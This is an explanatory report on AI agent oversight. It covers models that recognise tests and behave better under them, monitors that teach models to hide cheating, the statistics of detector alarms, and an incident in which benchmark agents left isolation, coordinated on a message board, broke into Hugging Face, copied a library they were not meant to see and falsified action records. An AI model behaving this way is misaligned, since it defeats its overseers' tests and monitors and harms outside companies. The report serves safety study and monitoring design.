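Agents may also change their behaviour because they recognise a test, even if they know nothing about the detector. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

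In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

By July 2026, agents were planning around the details of a particular test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that had read the published paper on the benchmark they were taking. They tried to satisfy a check they expected the grader to make, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include it. These agents spent days trying to cheat even though they recognised the test.

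Agents are especially likely to recognise provoked tests, because these tests have to create an opportunity to misbehave and an unusual opportunity may reveal the test. An observer who keeps records can wait for ordinary events instead. A forced price cut is fairly unlikely to reveal the test because real rivals cut their prices too, but a sudden invitation to join a secret scheme is more suspicious.

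Suppose an agent breaks the rules at 20% of real opportunities, but recognises 90% of tests and always complies when it recognises one. It will break the rules in only 2% of tests. Similarly, if 300 independent tests produce no violations, an observer would normally conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. But if the agent recognised 270 of those tests, only the other 30 were informative, and they show only that the rate is below about 10%.

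Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes a new evaluation of how often models break into computer systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers use. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test, because the instructions also encourage models to stay within bounds. But a rate measured in one set-up can be a very poor estimate of the rate in another.

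### Observing with a detector or training against it

A developer can use a detector only for monitoring and send its alarms to a person who decides what to do. The developer can also use it in training, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward after each alarm. Training then favours any change that prevents alarms, whether the agent stops misbehaving or only stops producing the signal that triggers them.

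The table gives a made-up example with a penalty of 2 for each alarm. The detector usually recognises the first kind of cheating because it resembles the detector's training examples.

| Behaviour | Extra reward from the task | Chance of an alarm | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| Cheating that resembles the examples | 1 | 90% | −0.80 |
| Cheating that does not | 0.8 | 10% | 0.60 |

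If the agent learns the behaviour in the last row, alarms will fall from 90% to 10% of episodes while it cheats in all of them. A penalty above about 8.9 would make honest behaviour the agent's best option, but no penalty would help if the detector's recall for the less familiar cheating were no higher than its false alarm rate.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had one language model read another's reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they used the monitor to penalise the monitored model during training, too much optimisation taught that model to hide its intent while still cheating at a significant rate. Rose and colleagues cite this as evidence that monitoring reasoning is fragile under optimisation pressure.

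Probes may have a similar weakness. Mohsin and Rahman cite studies in which probes detected models that had learned to misbehave after a trigger, or that denied having a hidden goal. But they also cite Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars but Miss Fanatics* (2026), which found that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade such probes. A penalty on the harmful act itself, such as CURB's penalty on changes in a seller's pricing, is harder to evade in this way.

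Leaving misbehaviour unpenalised also causes problems. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the main model in the Hugging Face incident, it found that cheating had sometimes been rewarded. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and received full credit. Similar cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

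OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning and has separately announced that it is giving this work significantly more computing power. It is also adding reward models that identify and discourage misaligned behaviour during training, but its description of the plan doesn't specify whether these reward models will score the reasoning. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

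A developer can partly check a penalty's effect by keeping a different kind of detector out of training. If alarms from the detector used in training fall while the other detector's alarms stay level, the agent has probably learned to avoid the signal. The check fails if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the second detector also stops raising alarms.

### How many alarms are true

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. If a share g of episodes is guilty, and the detector has recall r and false alarm rate f, that probability is

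P(guilty | alarm) = g × r / [g × r + (1 − g) × f].

Suppose one episode in 1,000 involves misbehaviour. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe for detecting an agent's own decision had a recall of 45% at a 1% false alarm rate. The table shows what these figures imply for a million episodes, and then does the same for two ways of reaching a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Guilty episodes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
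|---|---|---|---|
| 45% recall, 1% false alarm rate | 450 | 9,990 | 4% |
| Better detector: 45% recall, 0.1% false alarm rate | 450 | 999 | 31% |
| First detector with a higher threshold: 19% recall, 0.1% false alarm rate | 187 | 999 | 16% |

The first detector raises about 23 alarms for each guilty episode it catches, and it misses 550 guilty episodes. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% with the same recall would make nearly a third of the alarms true. Raising the threshold usually can't achieve this, because the detector then misses more guilty episodes. The last row shows that raising the threshold removes more than half of the recall, assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

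A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's true rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent innocent runs, even if it raises no alarms in any of them. Mohsin and Rahman had only 300 to 400 innocent runs for each of their repeat tests on other models and a second task, and they acknowledge that their results at low false alarm rates are uncertain.

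A second check can remove many false alarms. If an independent check confirms 90% of the first detector's true alarms and 5% of its false ones, about 45% of the confirmed alarms are true. The two checks must make different mistakes, because two probes that both respond to private instructions would flag the same honest agents.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how much work and disruption each one causes. At OpenAI, the most severe alerts now go to staff on call day and night. If the responding teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A monitor that wrongly raised such an alert in 0.1% of runs would trigger 1,000 of these investigations per million runs. That is a plausible scale, since OpenAI's retrospective reviews covered millions of runs.

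Misbehaviour may also be concentrated in one group, which makes alarms about that group's members more credible. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. If a detector had 45% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about 98% of its alarms about these 1,200 agents would be correct. An operator who has confirmed one case should therefore take weaker signals from connected agents more seriously.

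### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. While looking for a way around them, agents found they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

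OpenAI discovered its agents' role through ordinary security alerts and Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server under heavy agent traffic | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
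| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity linked to the package server | Staff investigated and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Comparing the two companies' records revealed the connection. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server.

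Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. In the clearest case, staff traced the 27 June alert to the right source but still let the run continue, so a more accurate detector alone would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

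OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI is judging the monitor on an incident it has already studied, and it gives no false alarm rate with the claim.

### What the investigators could learn

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

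The investigators started with about 285 transcripts from OpenAI, selected by a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and found the senders of 99 in the transcripts. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

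The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR spent about $400,000 in computing credits on agents to analyse them. These agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule out that it had.

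METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, although their actions alone suggest that they wanted to steal answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave stealing answers as the motive before METR published its findings, and OpenAI's technical report still describes agents looking for solutions online. METR used analysis agents to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The analysis agents found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. They judged the grader to be the main motive in about 60 cases and solutions or attempts in about 30. METR did not check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

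The order of events better supports METR's account. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful break-in. They already had the answer they needed to submit, but they continued because they wrongly believed that the grader would reject a flag obtained this way.

OpenAI's evidence also suggests that the impossible tasks were a cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. A record of the same models working briefly on solvable tasks might have shown little of this behaviour.

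Most of the evidence about motive comes from reasoning that the agents made little effort to hide. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions to deceive the grader but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI doesn't train on reasoning, but isn't sure. The agents rarely discussed hiding from people, although a scan could have missed a few serious cases.

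The record of actions was less reliable. METR found falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out more careful ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two organisations may be referring to different logs, but the altered outputs reached the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

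METR could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.
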